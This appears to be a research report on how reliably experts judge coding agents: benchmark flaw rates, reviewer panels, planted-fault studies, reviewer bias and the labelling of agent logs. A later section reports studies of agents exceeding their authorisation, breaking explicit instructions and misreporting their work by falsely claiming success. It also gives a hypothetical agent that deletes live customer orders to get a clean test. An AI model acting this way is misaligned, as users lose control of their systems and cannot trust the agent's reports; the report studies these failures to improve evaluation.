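This is hard to reconcile with three careful, independent annotators. If each had caught 70% of flawed tasks, all three would have missed only 2.7% of them. For all three to miss 82, there would have to have been more than 3,000 flawed tasks, but OpenAI examined only 1,699 tasks in total. Even if all of the roughly 1,160 tasks it removed were flawed, each annotator can have caught at most about 60% of flawed tasks. OpenAI thinks the filter removed too many tasks, so the real figure is probably lower, unless the annotators tended to overlook the same flaws.

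There is some evidence that annotators can all miss the same problem. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two of the researchers reread the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had approved. They discarded 148, either because a test demanded an exact error message that the description did not give or because the two researchers could not agree. The annotators' instructions had specifically told them to check error messages.

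When the agreement threshold is low, every objection counts, but faults that nobody objects to go unnoticed. OpenAI's filter probably discarded hundreds of usable tasks, and it still kept dozens of broken ones.

The audit had the opposite weakness, because at least six engineers reviewed each task and any of them could report a flaw. If each of six reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks, at least one of them will object to 47% of sound tasks. The 59.4% would therefore be much less credible without the second team's check. OpenAI also selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the rate among the remaining tasks should be much lower.

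### How serious does a flaw have to be?

Estimates of how much of SWE-bench Verified is flawed range from 5% to 23%. Differences in how severe a flaw must be to count seem to explain a good part of that range.

Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved. They judged 14 invalid and extrapolated that between 5% and 10% of the whole benchmark is invalid. Their standard was deliberately strict. For example, they counted one task as flawed because its description mentioned a failure with negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. Many engineers would say that anyone fixing the hours should have thought of the minutes. Brand and Denain say that a looser standard could put the rate nearer 5%.

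*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* rates the strictness of tests from 1 to 4. A 3 means a test accepts only one visible result where several would be valid, such as a particular order for a list. A 4 means it checks how the repair was written, for example by calling a private function that isn't named in the description. Even with the same two AI judges and the same 500 tasks, the share counted as flawed depends heavily on the rule for counting them.

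| Rule | Tasks counted as flawed |
|---|---|
| Either judge gives a 3 or 4 | 41% |
| Both judges give a 3 or 4 | 23% |
| Both judges give a 4 | 8% |

The study's headline figure is 23%. Raising the severity threshold by one point would have brought this figure within Brand and Denain's range, and lowering the agreement threshold would have nearly doubled it.

The choice of threshold also affects the ranking of agents. If every patch that passed the study's loosened tests counted as a success, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank, by up to 10 places. The two submissions tied for first would fall to third and fourth.

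The gains are upper bounds, but the submissions gained only two to six tasks each when the researchers loosened tests that neither judge had flagged. The rankings change easily mainly because the scores are close. The first submission had solved only 43 more tasks than the thirtieth. The paper also cites a project called SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of previously accepted patches and changed the rank of all 30 submissions.

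### Which agents lose most when quality counts

Senior SWE-Bench allows the most direct comparison of two severity thresholds, because Snorkel AI applies both to the same attempts. The basic solve rate counts all correct attempts, while the tasteful solve rate counts only those that also pass the quality checks, including criteria specific to the task.

The quality checks lowered the solve rates of the 23 models on the leaderboard by 7 to 30 percentage points. METR's maintainers lowered test scores by 35 points, or 24 after adjustment, but for older models on different tasks.

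| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of basic solutions that also passed the quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% (1st) | 34.7% (joint 3rd) | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% (2nd) | 39.3% (1st) | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% (5th) | 27.7% (10th) | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% (joint 14th) | 30.5% (7th) | 69% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% (joint 14th) | 14.7% (21st) | 33% |
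| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% (20th) | 27.4% (joint 11th) | 74% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash are indistinguishable on the basic measure, but Opus 4.8 has twice the tasteful solve rate. Gemini 4 Argon is 12 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on basic solves but about 3 points behind it on tasteful ones, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure.

Many of the smaller swaps in rank mean little. Judging from the percentages, each model had only about 90 to 95 scored attempts, so the difference between two models has a standard error of around 7 points. Claude Opus 5's lead over Opus 5.5 on the basic measure is 0.3 points, far smaller than that error, and even Argon's 12-point lead could be chance.

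The evidence that the quality checks treat models differently is stronger. They eliminated 29% of all Argon's attempts and 14% of Opus 4.8's, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. This is less convincing because these two models stand out from a list of 23, where some large differences will arise by chance. The order at the top is fairly stable, with the six models that have the best tasteful rates all among the best seven on the basic measure.

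*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) also finds that models rank differently on SWE-bench Verified and on its own benchmark of taste, in which models choose between two candidates. Among 11 models, GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on SWE-bench Verified and second on taste, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on SWE-bench Verified and tenth on taste. The correlation between the two sets of scores could be anywhere from almost zero (0.04) to very strong (0.89). This is weaker evidence about severity bars than Snorkel AI's, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks and questions as well as in how demanding they are.

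A threshold can also be too high to tell agents apart. Snorkel AI lists a tasteful solve rate of 0% for 32 of the benchmark's 50 public tasks. In July 2026, when about half of all the tasks had a rate of zero, Henry Ehrenberg said at least one agent had passed the basic checks on most of them. On those tasks, the basic checks help separate stronger agents from weaker ones, but the tasteful threshold gives every agent the same mark.

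## Who counts as a qualified reviewer, and how often are qualified reviewers wrong?

The panel calculations assumed that each reviewer notices 70% of real faults. When researchers planted faults in code, developers usually found fewer than that, and years of experience did not clearly help. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a panel just because its members are senior.

### Five ways to choose reviewers

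An evaluator can choose reviewers by job title, years of experience, contributions to the codebase, authority to merge changes, or performance on a test.

Job titles are easy to collect but reveal little about skill. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (Malik, Carver and Eisty, 2025) surveyed self-identified research software engineers, seven of whom had held the role for less than a year.

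Years of experience are a more precise criterion, but they could be years of programming, reviewing or working on one particular project. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of the operating system Chromium OS, measured experience by familiarity with the project. It acknowledges that a different measure might have produced different results.

A count of commits (saved sets of changes) identifies people who know the codebase, but many of them never review anyone else's work. In *Reviewing Career Paths of the OpenStack Developers*, van Wesel, Lin and colleagues found that only 3% of contributors who wrote code without reviewing it later became reviewers. A panel of the people with the most commits could therefore have very little practice at reviewing.

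Authority to merge is better evidence, because it shows that a project trusts someone's judgement. Of 329 core reviewers on one OpenStack list, 96% had used their authority to approve or block changes. But among 835 people who had been core reviewers, 56% gained the status after at most one release cycle of activity, which is about six months. Van Wesel and colleagues suspect that companies encourage employees to obtain it, so the status may partly reflect an employer's interests.

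A test on cases with known answers, such as the exercise OpenAI gave its annotators, measures the relevant skill directly. But the people who wrote the answers could be wrong. If the engineers who labelled the cases had all overlooked some type of flaw, a candidate who noticed it would have lost marks.

### Maintainers and outside engineers

Maintainers know things an outsider can't easily discover. Ana objects to the duplicated helper in the online shop's code because she knows the original exists. She may also know why the team rejected a similar design three years ago, or which odd-looking line prevents a crash on an old phone.

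Familiarity with the exact code may matter less than this suggests. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) describes research in which a reviewer's general coding experience had the largest positive effect on how useful their comments were, while having written or reviewed the file in question had no significant association with usefulness. However, this research measured the usefulness of comments rather than the correctness of verdicts, and a reviewer can know a project well without having worked on a particular file.

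Outsiders can notice faults that insiders have stopped seeing or never learned to look for. In one experiment, a program wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log. Only one of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions noticed. That person worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about sensitive information in logs.

Projects with very capable maintainers also merge serious faults. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 265 security flaws from the history of nine major projects, including the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all came from a change that maintainers had accepted without noticing the flaw. Approval by insiders is therefore weak evidence that a change is safe, though outsiders might not have caught these flaws either.

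The better judge therefore depends on the fault. Ana and Ben are best placed to judge the duplicated helper, but a security specialist who has never seen the codebase may be more reliable than either of them on whether attackers could read customers' passwords.

### Finding experts without an answer key

People usually check whether somebody is an expert by comparing their answers with correct ones. But *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that correct answers are rarely available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts.

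Evaluators often choose reviewers by agreement, keeping those whose verdicts match those of established experts. This is circular, because somebody first has to choose the established experts. A candidate who sees a fault that those experts all miss will also look like a poor reviewer. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) object in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that people may agree on poor answers.

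Weiss and his colleague Shanteau had proposed an alternative in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). An expert should give different answers to different cases (discrimination) and similar answers when the same case comes up again (consistency). The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau measure, or CWS, combines the two:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

An evaluator calculates it by having each reviewer rate the same patches more than once. For example, Ana and Dev might each rate three patches twice on a scale from 0 to 10.

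| Reviewer | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 9, 8 |
| Dev | 5, 7 | 6, 4 | 8, 6 |

1. Ana's average ratings for the three patches are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and her overall average is 5.5.
2. Discrimination is the variance between patches. It equals the number of ratings per patch, multiplied by the sum of squared distances between each patch's average and the overall average, divided by the number of patches minus one. For Ana, this is 2 × (9 + 0 + 9) / 2 = 18.
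3. Inconsistency is the variance within patches. Each of Ana's six ratings is 0.5 away from its patch's average, so the squared distances add up to 1.5. Dividing by 3 (six ratings minus three patches) gives 0.5.
4. Ana's CWS is 18 / 0.5 = 36.

Dev's discrimination and inconsistency are both 2, so his CWS is 1. Someone who rated a large number of patches at random would also score about 1.

The measure needs no answer key and no other reviewers, but a person can score well on it and still be wrong. If Ana reversed her scale, giving the worst patch the highest mark, her CWS would still be 36. A reviewer who rated patches purely by their length would be perfectly consistent. Weiss and colleagues regard a high score as necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

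They tested the measure on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did sums in their heads, and 12 golfers putted towards a target. Rankings by CWS and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. These figures are rough because so few people took part, but CWS evidently measured some real skill.

In both tasks, the people whose answers were closest to the group's average also tended to be the most accurate. We would expect this when most people are roughly right and err in different directions. It is not evidence that agreement identifies accurate reviewers when nearly everyone overlooks a fault.

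Consistency is also harder to test with patches than with sums, because a reviewer who remembers the first verdict will probably repeat it. An evaluator would have to leave a long gap between reviews or disguise the patch, for example by renaming its functions. CWS is therefore better for screening out erratic reviewers than for certifying good ones.

### How many planted faults do reviewers catch?

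Researchers can plant faults in a program so that they know what reviewers should find. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 short programs, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to errors of logic. The 29 reviewers had a median of ten years' programming experience. Working without help, they found a median of half the faults in a program.

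Three larger online experiments tested particular faults:

- *First Come First Served* (2022) used two ordinary bugs. One denied a discount to some customers who were entitled to it, and the other charged too much for shipping to the UK.
- *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) gave some reviewers code that was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which somebody types database commands into an input field. Other reviewers got a less familiar fault with the same cause, a failure to check what the user had entered.
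- *Less is More* (2022) used the password log and an outdated method of scrambling passwords. The experimenters told some reviewers to look for security problems and gave others no special instructions.

| Study | Planted fault | Reviewers | Share who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First Come First Served* | Missing discount | 106 | 49% |
| *First Come First Served* | Wrong shipping cost | 106 | 47% |
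| *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* | SQL injection | 80 | 65% |
| *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* | Less familiar form | 66 | 21% |
| *Less is More* | Passwords in a log, no instructions | 33 | 3% |
| *Less is More* | Outdated scrambling, no instructions | 33 | 21% |
| *Less is More* | Passwords in a log, told to check security | 41 | 46% |
| *Less is More* | Outdated scrambling, told to check security | 41 | 61% |

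All of these rates are below 70%. In *First Come First Served*, 30 of the 106 reviewers found neither of the two bugs in the code.

The participants were volunteers, and not all of them were professional developers. They read unfamiliar code in an experiment that had no consequences for them, so maintainers might do better on their own projects. But reviewers at work have other things to do, and many of them skim.

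The instructions made a large difference. If five reviewers judge independently and each has a 21% chance of noticing the outdated scrambling, a majority will object only about 7% of the time. If each has a 61% chance, a majority will object about 70% of the time. A panel asked only "Would you merge this?" could pass a dangerous patch that the same people would have rejected if the instructions had mentioned security.

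These experiments measure how often reviewers miss faults. There is much less evidence on how often reviewers object to sound code, apart from METR's test with changes that the projects had already merged.

Reviewers may also be better at judging maintainability than at finding deep bugs. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents have superseded human inspection, citing earlier research. In one study, style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent dominated the review comments. Another concluded that reviews at Microsoft mostly missed deep logic errors and were more valuable for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If that is right, a panel's verdict on the shop's duplicated helper deserves more trust than its verdict on whether the new function handles every postcode.

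### Does experience predict who finds the faults?

In all four experiments, years of work as a developer did not significantly predict whether people found the faults. A study can miss an effect simply because it is too small, so the range of plausible effects matters more. Based on the figures that Tufano and colleagues report, ten more years of programming could lower a reviewer's odds of finding a given fault by as much as 45% or raise them by as much as 30%. If their model's margins of error are right, that range allows for a modest benefit but not a large one.

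More specific habits predicted success better. People who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find the input-checking faults and the passwords in the log. Frequent code reviewers were also more likely to find the input-checking faults, but in *First Come First Served* they were apparently less likely to find the shipping bug.

Other research finds a benefit from experience. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes a study by Porter and colleagues in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review found. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* cites a link between more experienced reviewers and fewer bugs.

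Both sets of findings could be correct. Reviewers in the experiments read short, self-contained programs, where knowledge of a large system doesn't help. Studies of real projects can detect the value of that knowledge, but they can also mislead, because experienced reviewers may review different kinds of changes from everyone else.

Years of service are a poor substitute for a test. An evaluator who needs a panel to judge security will learn more about its members by checking whether they find a few planted vulnerabilities than by reading their CVs.

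### What reviewers know about the author

Reviewers may judge code differently when they know who wrote it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. All reviewed the same four pieces of code, but the experimenters randomly varied whether each author appeared to be a junior ("Level 1") or a very senior ("Principal") engineer. They also varied whether the description said the author had used AI.

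The senior title raised ratings of the code by 0.15 standard deviations and ratings of the author's competence by 0.18. Senior reviewers showed much the same bias as junior ones. The effect on code ratings is small, but if ratings follow a bell curve, it would raise the share of reviewers who pass a borderline patch from 50% to about 56%. The title did not change how many comments reviewers left, so it may affect scores more than the search for faults.

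Real projects show a similar pattern, although it is harder to interpret. *Contemporary Peer Code Review Practices and Associated Benefits* (Bosu, 2015) found that developers with better reputations got quicker feedback and had their changes accepted more often, but some of them presumably also wrote better code. Butler and colleagues compared their result with a study of more than two million code reviews at Google, where senior authors met much less resistance than junior ones. They estimate very roughly that bias could account for a third of that difference.

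The name of a well-known model could have the same effect as a job title, so an evaluator who compares agents should probably hide which agent wrote each patch.

### What reviewers know about AI involvement

In the Microsoft experiment, ratings hardly changed when the description said the author had used AI. The effect on perceived competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.06. Some reviewers may not have noticed the sentence about AI use, which would hide a real effect.

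Other studies did find a penalty. Butler and colleagues describe one at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

But neither study quite fits the evaluation of agents, because both presented a human author who had used AI as a tool. In an experiment from before large language models, reviewers rejected patches presented as the work of a machine alone more often than patches presented as a human's. Until somebody repeats that experiment with current agents, evaluators can't assume that reviewers who are used to AI will judge an agent's patch as they would a colleague's.

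### What reviewers know about the outcome

Knowing the outcome of a piece of work can change how people judge the work itself, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. Outcome bias probably affected the rater in Dautovi and Wu's study who favoured merged pull requests.

Telling reviewers that something went wrong helps only some of them find it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, the experimenters told reviewers who had missed a vulnerability that the code contained one, and invited them to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the less familiar vulnerability did. Several reviewers who failed again had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

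An evaluator who tells a panel "this patch caused an outage" can expect the panel to find more real faults but sometimes blame the wrong thing. The panel may also judge a reasonable choice to be an error because the result was bad. It would be safer to collect a verdict first, then reveal the outcome and ask again, keeping both answers.

### Why a whole panel can miss the same fault

A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes. But engineers learn from similar books and colleagues, so they tend to check for similar things. That probably explains why reviewers caught SQL injection, a textbook example, three times as often as a related but less familiar vulnerability.

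Reviewers also share assumptions about what a review is for. Of those who missed the faults in the *Less is More* study, one said they had been reviewing for structure and readability rather than security. Three said that finding the outdated scrambling was not their responsibility, and one of these assumed there would be a separate security assessment. If all five members of a panel assume that somebody else is checking, their unanimous vote will be worthless because nobody has checked.

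The way software displays a patch can lead reviewers to miss the same bugs. Code-review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and an analysis of pull requests in 138 Java projects found that later files received fewer comments. *First Come First Served* tested whether the order itself mattered. When the file with the discount bug came first, 61% of reviewers found the bug, compared with 36% when it came last. The effect was weaker for the other bug and could be due to chance. Most participants thought the order had made no difference to them. An evaluator can easily keep file order from affecting all reviewers the same way by showing each one the files in a different order.

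Some faults are invisible in the diff, the display of changed lines that reviewers normally read. Yang and colleagues give an example from Wasmtime, a program that runs other programs in a restricted environment. A change made one function expect a different numbering system for tables of data, but one piece of code that called the function still used the old numbering. The function could therefore open the wrong table. A reviewer could recognise this only by reading unchanged code outside the diff, so adding more reviewers who read only the diff would not help.

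AI assistants may be making reviewers' comments more alike. Tufano and colleagues gave some of their reviewers a review by ChatGPT as a starting point. These reviewers kept 89% of the issues in it and found a median of half the planted faults, the same as reviewers without help. But they concentrated on the places that ChatGPT had pointed to. Across 24 reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 in 24 unaided reviews. A panel of reviewers who all used the assistant would therefore probably cover less of the code than an unaided panel.

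That experiment used a model from the GPT-4 era. A better assistant would find more problems, but it could still make reviewers' opinions less varied. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that AI reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. In the Microsoft experiment, 81% of engineers said they used AI at least occasionally when reviewing code. If an evaluator recruits five engineers without asking whether they use AI, all five opinions may come from the same model.

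### Checking verdicts against what happened later

If experts can all be wrong, an evaluator might prefer to wait and see whether a patch causes trouble. Common signs of trouble are reverts (changes that undo earlier ones), bug reports, and follow-up repairs.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer using AI. The company succeeded within ten months, but its reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written human comments fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

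These changes had no visible effect on the outcomes. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than to open a new feature.

The lost human reviews may not have been preventing many serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught those faults instead. Alternatively, the outcome measures may have been too crude to detect the damage. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Their measures cover a short period and would not capture incidents, undiscovered defects or code that had become harder to maintain. The share of reverts can also fall while reverts increase, if the total number of pull requests grows faster. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer had increased 1.4-fold, while all pull requests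 had increased 1.8-fold.

Many faults take years to surface. *PROBE* (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 codebases on a chosen date and that people later fixed. From the rate of repairs, it estimates that people would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 such bugs within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. A perfect reviewer who listed exactly those bugs on the first day would seem to be right only 26% to 47% of the time, because the rest would look like false alarms until they were fixed.

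The records also contain errors. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 bugs by hand, they rejected 12 as incorrect. An AI agent had rejected 17 of the same 100, but the two lists had only six bugs in common.

Confirming a fault does not identify the patch that caused it. Automatic tools usually attribute the fault to whichever change last touched the repaired lines, which Yang and colleagues consider unreliable. They preferred to run the same attack on the code before the suspect change, after it, and after the repair. The attack should succeed only on the second version. Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 of their 265 cases. People had to decide the other 48, so the outcome check still depended partly on expert judgement.

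Outcomes are therefore better at showing that an approval was wrong than that it was right. If the shop's parcels start going to the wrong address and somebody traces the problem to the new postcode function, the panel that approved it was wrong, but a year without complaints doesn't show that the panel was right. No outcome is likely to settle the argument over the duplicated helper, because it adds a few minutes of work whenever somebody changes the code, and nobody records that time.

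### How standards may shift as agents write more code

By the end of the study by He and colleagues, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and each reviewer was handling twice as many as before. The merge rate stayed nearly the same, but in 2026 a larger share of merged pull requests had received no comments or no human review. An evaluator who used merges as ground truth would have concluded that the standard was stable, even though the code was getting less scrutiny.

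Reviewers had not become more lenient in every respect. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same authors, and took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review. Surveys can't easily settle whether reviewers now apply different standards to AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about stricter criteria for it, but warns that their answers are perceptions, not observations of what they did.

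The contrast between Microsoft and the Chinese company suggests that people stop penalising AI-written work once they use AI themselves. If so, agents will get better marks as more reviewers adopt AI, even if the code stays the same, and the higher marks would look like technical progress.

Local conventions may also shift. Several evaluators ask whether a patch fits the surrounding code, but agents now write much of that code. If agents add six more copies of the shop's postcode function, a seventh will match local practice, and Ana will find it harder to call that copy an error.

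The pool of reviewers also changes. In OpenStack, more than half of the part-time core reviewers who gave up the role did so within a year. Those who remain may get less practice if automated tools take over most reviews, and some of the planted-fault evidence suggests that practice helps. To check whether reviewers' standards have changed, an evaluator can give each new panel some patches that an earlier panel judged. If the new panel accepts more of them, the change is in the reviewers rather than the agents, because the patches are the same.

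## How are mistakes judged when they lie in what the agent did, not in its code?

A panel that reviews a patch sees only the agent's code changes, so it can't detect misconduct that leaves no trace in them. Suppose the agent that fixed the online shop's checkout page had also logged in to the live customer database and deleted some old orders to get a clean test result. Ana, Ben and the others would have voted the same way on whether to merge the patch, because it wouldn't show the deletion.

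Reviewers also need more than the patch when an agent fails because of one early error. For example, an agent may submit a useless patch after 40 steps because it opened the wrong folder at step 2. The patch is easy to reject, but to learn from the failure, reviewers have to establish where the run went wrong, what kind of mistake the agent made and what caused it. They may disagree about all of this even if they agree that the run failed.

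### Judging a log instead of a patch

*FrontierCode* and similar benchmarks can block a patch for exceeding its scope, but only if the excess appears in the edits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) covers actions that don't appear in the edits. It treats the problem as one of authorisation rather than capability, because an agent can complete its task and still do damage by taking steps the user never authorised.

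It is hard to test whether an agent will overstep its limits. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so agents have to infer it. If an evaluator writes the limits into the instructions, the agent only has to compare its actions with the text, which is a different and easier skill. The evaluator also has to record every channel through which the agent could overstep, since nobody can judge an action that is missing from the log.

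People who read logs need written criteria as well. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 runs, and a majority vote settled each label. Most engineers would probably accept the rule that changes to the agent's working environment were violations only if the task didn't need or authorise them. But reading any file outside a predefined set before acting also counted as a violation, though many engineers would call such reading careful. Another criterion was using more resources than is "reasonable", and the annotators had to decide what that meant.

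### What developers object to

An evaluator can also look at how the person who gave the instructions reacted. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories. They counted an episode only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, checked whether the conversation supported each one, and kept 16,118.

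The same model labelled what went wrong, sometimes with more than one label per episode.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming success | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request (overreach) | 10.2% |
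| Ran malformed commands | 2.9% |

Fewer than one episode in five involved faulty code. A panel given the patch and the developer's instructions could detect some of the other failures, but a false claim of success appears only in the conversation.

In one case of overreach, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer had wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The edit worked as the agent intended, so a reviewer who saw only the edit might have found nothing wrong.

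The 10.2% depends heavily on the requirement that somebody objected. About 15% of the discarded candidates, roughly 2,060, concerned an action that the developer hadn't requested but showed no sign of minding. Counting them all would more than double the 1,640 or so episodes of overreach that remained. Some of these developers were presumably glad of the extra work, and others may not have noticed it.

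To check the results, Tang and colleagues had two annotators review 200 of the retained episodes, and the annotators judged 93% of them genuine. Two researchers then labelled 100 episodes independently and discussed them to agree on a final set of labels. Tang and colleagues compared the AI's labels with this set.

| Label | Researchers agreed with each other | AI matched the agreed label |
|---|---|---|
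| What went wrong | 79% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 72% |
| Severity of damage | 71% | 64% |

The paper does not report a kappa. If the researchers used each cause about as often as the AI did, they would have agreed on roughly a quarter of the causes by chance, which implies a kappa slightly over 0.5.

For 26.9% of episodes, the AI judged that the cause could not be determined from the log. The share was about half for faulty code and for misreported work, where the cause often depends on files or program states that the conversation doesn't include.

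### Does a user's objection prove a mistake?

The user is usually the better judge of what the agent was allowed to do. If Ana had told the agent to leave the invoices alone, her complaint would be enough to establish that editing them was a mistake, even if five senior engineers elsewhere thought the edit harmless. If she objects that the code is incorrect, her objection is a reason to investigate, but a reviewer who runs the code may know better.

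Users also come back because they have thought of something new. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates requests that add or clarify a requirement from reports that a stated requirement has failed. In one of its tasks, the user of a drawing program makes a new request for the lines between shapes to reroute when someone drags a shape. If the user later reports that a line stayed where it was, the agent has failed to meet that requirement.

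The 61 tasks introduce 147 groups of requirements after the opening request. Of these, 85 depend on information that was not available earlier, and only 16 follow from earlier requests closely enough to settle exactly what the software should do. The tasks are constructed, so the proportions may differ in real sessions. Still, an evaluator who treated every follow-up as an objection would often blame agents for missing requirements they could not have known.

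Some objections fall between the two kinds. One developer in the study by Tang and colleagues asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues count this as misread intent caused by an underspecified instruction, but a senior reviewer might say that the agent chose a defensible reading of a vague request. The episode should count toward how often agents need correcting, but it is weak evidence of an error.

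A user's silence is even weaker evidence, because developers who quietly fix or discard an agent's work leave no objection in the log. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide minor coding faults more often than failures to follow instructions, so the table probably understates the share of faulty code.

The measured rate of objections also depends on how an objection is defined. An earlier study of one of Tang and colleagues' two data sources found that users pushed back in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues required evidence of a specific breakdown and found about one episode for every 20 user turns in command-line sessions.

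### Where did the run go wrong?

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. In each run, they marked the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no recovery at around step 12, and the first visible sign at around step 16.

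In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. At step 6, it tried to set up a branch, again got no output, and carried on. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23, when it tried to save its work.

Zhao and colleagues put the decisive error at step 2 and the point of no recovery at step 6. Another reviewer might excuse the first mistake and blame the agent for ignoring the second silence.

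Published definitions differ in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the decisive step, which would have prevented the failure if corrected, and the origin, which is the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. In that paper, the two are not expected to be the same step.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider which agent was supposed to catch the mistake. If one agent invents a fact at step 10 and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 12, they place the decisive failure at step 12. Two reviewers who define the decisive failure differently could choose different steps without either being wrong.

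Reviewers who share a definition can agree quite well about which step was the mistake. They may agree less about the mistake's category, as the three annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) did.

| Study | Agreement on the step | Agreement on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Weighted kappa of at least 0.94 | Kappa 0.83 for the cause |
| Chen and colleagues | Alpha 0.64 | Alpha 0.72 for the component responsible |
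| *TRAJDEBUG*, first set of runs | Kappa 0.91 | "Fair" for one category label |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, longer runs with more code | Kappa 0.674 | "Fair" for the same label |

Two of these results probably overstate independent agreement. Zhao and colleagues' annotators started from drafts by the model Claude Opus 4.6, so both saw the same suggested answer. Their weighted kappa also gives partial credit for choosing a nearby step. For the longer runs, *TRAJDEBUG* calculated agreement only after dropping the runs where no two annotators chose the same step. Chen and colleagues' figures come from a first round of independent labelling, before any discussion, and are probably the best guide to what a new panel would achieve.

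AI judges also disagree about which step caused a failure. For *ReCast* (2026), three models each looked for that step in 1,496 runs. All three agreed on 51% of the runs, and two agreed on another 23%. The remaining 26% went to manual review.

Missing information explains some of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues examined an older benchmark of 184 failures whose logs contain each agent's outputs but not its inputs. They concluded that developers could not reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21% of the cases.

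A run can succeed even if the agent makes an error along the way. In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. An evaluator who asked reviewers only whether the agent made a mistake would therefore count most of the successful runs as failures.

### What kind of mistake was it?

In *BUILT ON BROKEN ASSUMPTIONS (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the earlier ones. An AI judge then assigned one of 17 tags to each of 4,787 failed requests. To check how reliable such tags are, Cuadron and Gupta compared two AI judges on 275 failures from an earlier round of labelling. The judges chose the same tag for 55% of them, with a kappa of 0.47.

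Even when the judges chose different tags, they described the same mechanism. Suppose the shop's agent fixes a crash on the checkout page but leaves the same crash on the account page. One judge might call this a missed requirement and another an unverified assumption, although both know what happened. They disagree about what to call the mistake, so an evaluator would learn more from reading their explanations than from comparing their tags.

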